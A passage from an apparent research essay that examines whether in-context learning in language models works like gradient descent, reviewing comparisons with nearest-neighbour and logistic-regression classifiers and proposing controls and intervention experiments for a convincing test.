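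Narnoli and Surdeanu compared prompted models with much simpler learners. They gave the same demonstrations to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, to a logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, and to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among similar examples. For each question, they selected the training examples closest to it in meaning. Some of the accuracies with ten demonstrations were:

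| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88% | 88% | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| SST-2 | 72% | 73% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| SemEval-2019 (offensive language) | 46% | 56% | 70% | 62% | 59% |

On AG News, the language models mostly gave the same answers as the two classifiers. On SST-2, they did much better than the classifiers. Qwen scored 94 percent there whether it had one demonstration or 30, so it can have learned very little from the demonstrations. Agreement with the classifiers was high when the demonstrations were relevant to the question. Otherwise, Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest, the models rely on what they learned in pretraining.

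Overall, the language models' answers agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention behaves more like nearest neighbours than like gradient descent, but that doesn't follow for a single gradient step, because the weighted sum of labels it predicts is also a vote in which similar examples count for more. A single step from zero may well be closer to the nearest-neighbour vote than to their logistic regression, which is fully trained. The classifiers also used sentence vectors from a separate model, so some of the disagreement may come from the features rather than the learning rule.

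Other studies compare how well finetuning and in-context learning generalise, and their results differ. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared them using the same models and the same number of examples, and found that finetuned models can generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data. Earlier comparisons that favoured prompts had used models of different sizes. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) found that on tasks with a hidden pattern, models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters did much better with demonstrations in the prompt than with finetuning, even when finetuning used thousands of times more examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists differences in model size and datasets as a problem in such comparisons.

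A difference in generalisation between in-context learning and gradient descent is evidence against their equivalence only if everything else matches. However, *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) uses special training to try to make gradient updates imitate the effect of a prompt, which suggests that ordinary updates don't already do this.

### Controls for a convincing test

A convincing test would specify the layers, the implied inputs and labels, the starting weights, the loss and the learning rate before anyone runs the model. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the largest chosen learning rate was 1,250 times the smallest, but a pretrained model has the same weights for every dataset. If the learning rate has to differ between tasks, the hypothesis should state how the model gets it from the prompt. Researchers should at least choose the rate using different prompts from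 those they use to report the result.

The comparison also needs a floor and a ceiling. An untrained model provides a floor, as does a pretrained model given demonstrations from an unrelated task. We could estimate the ceiling by running the proposed algorithm twice with small differences, such as another random seed, and measuring the similarity between the two runs. A similarity of 0.2 would be impressive if the ceiling were 0.25 but disappointing if it were 0.95. Both procedures should make the same number of passes over the same demonstrations in the same order.

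We should test rival explanations as carefully as we test gradient descent. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show how to do this for small two-layer transformers, which they trained to predict sequences from random processes called Markov chains. They wrote down four possible predictors. Two identify which training process produced the sequence, and two estimate the next state from the sequence alone. Within each pair, one predictor counts single states and the other counts transitions. They then measured which predictor was closest to the network's output on sequences from both familiar and new processes. The new processes are essential because a network can predict sequences from familiar processes well by memorising those processes. They also cut individual connections in the network to find the ones that produced the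 behaviour.

For language models, the rival explanations should include nearest neighbours, task identification and pattern continuation, and the prompts should be ones for which these explanations predict different outputs. Strictly alternating labels show whether a model is learning from the labelled pairs or continuing the pattern of labels, and reversed labels show whether it is learning from the pairs or recalling familiar answers.

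To test the loss, we could repeat a demonstration and check whether the second copy has a smaller error signal. It should under squared error or cross-entropy, but not under an inner-product loss with fixed labels. The attention output alone would be misleading, because softmax also weakens the second copy. If a demonstration token has half the attention, adding an identical token raises their combined share to two thirds rather than doubling it to one. We'd have to measure the value vectors and the unnormalised attention weights separately, and check whether the second copy's value vector shrinks as it should under the proposed loss.

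The model's outputs could match the predicted ones even if it computes them in a different way, so the last step is to intervene. We could replace the value at one label token with the one the hypothesis predicts for a different label, make no other changes to the run, and check whether the answer moves by the predicted amount. Gao and Gao ran similar experiments, but they copied the replacement values from another run of the model. To test the implied loss, we would have to calculate those values from the loss.
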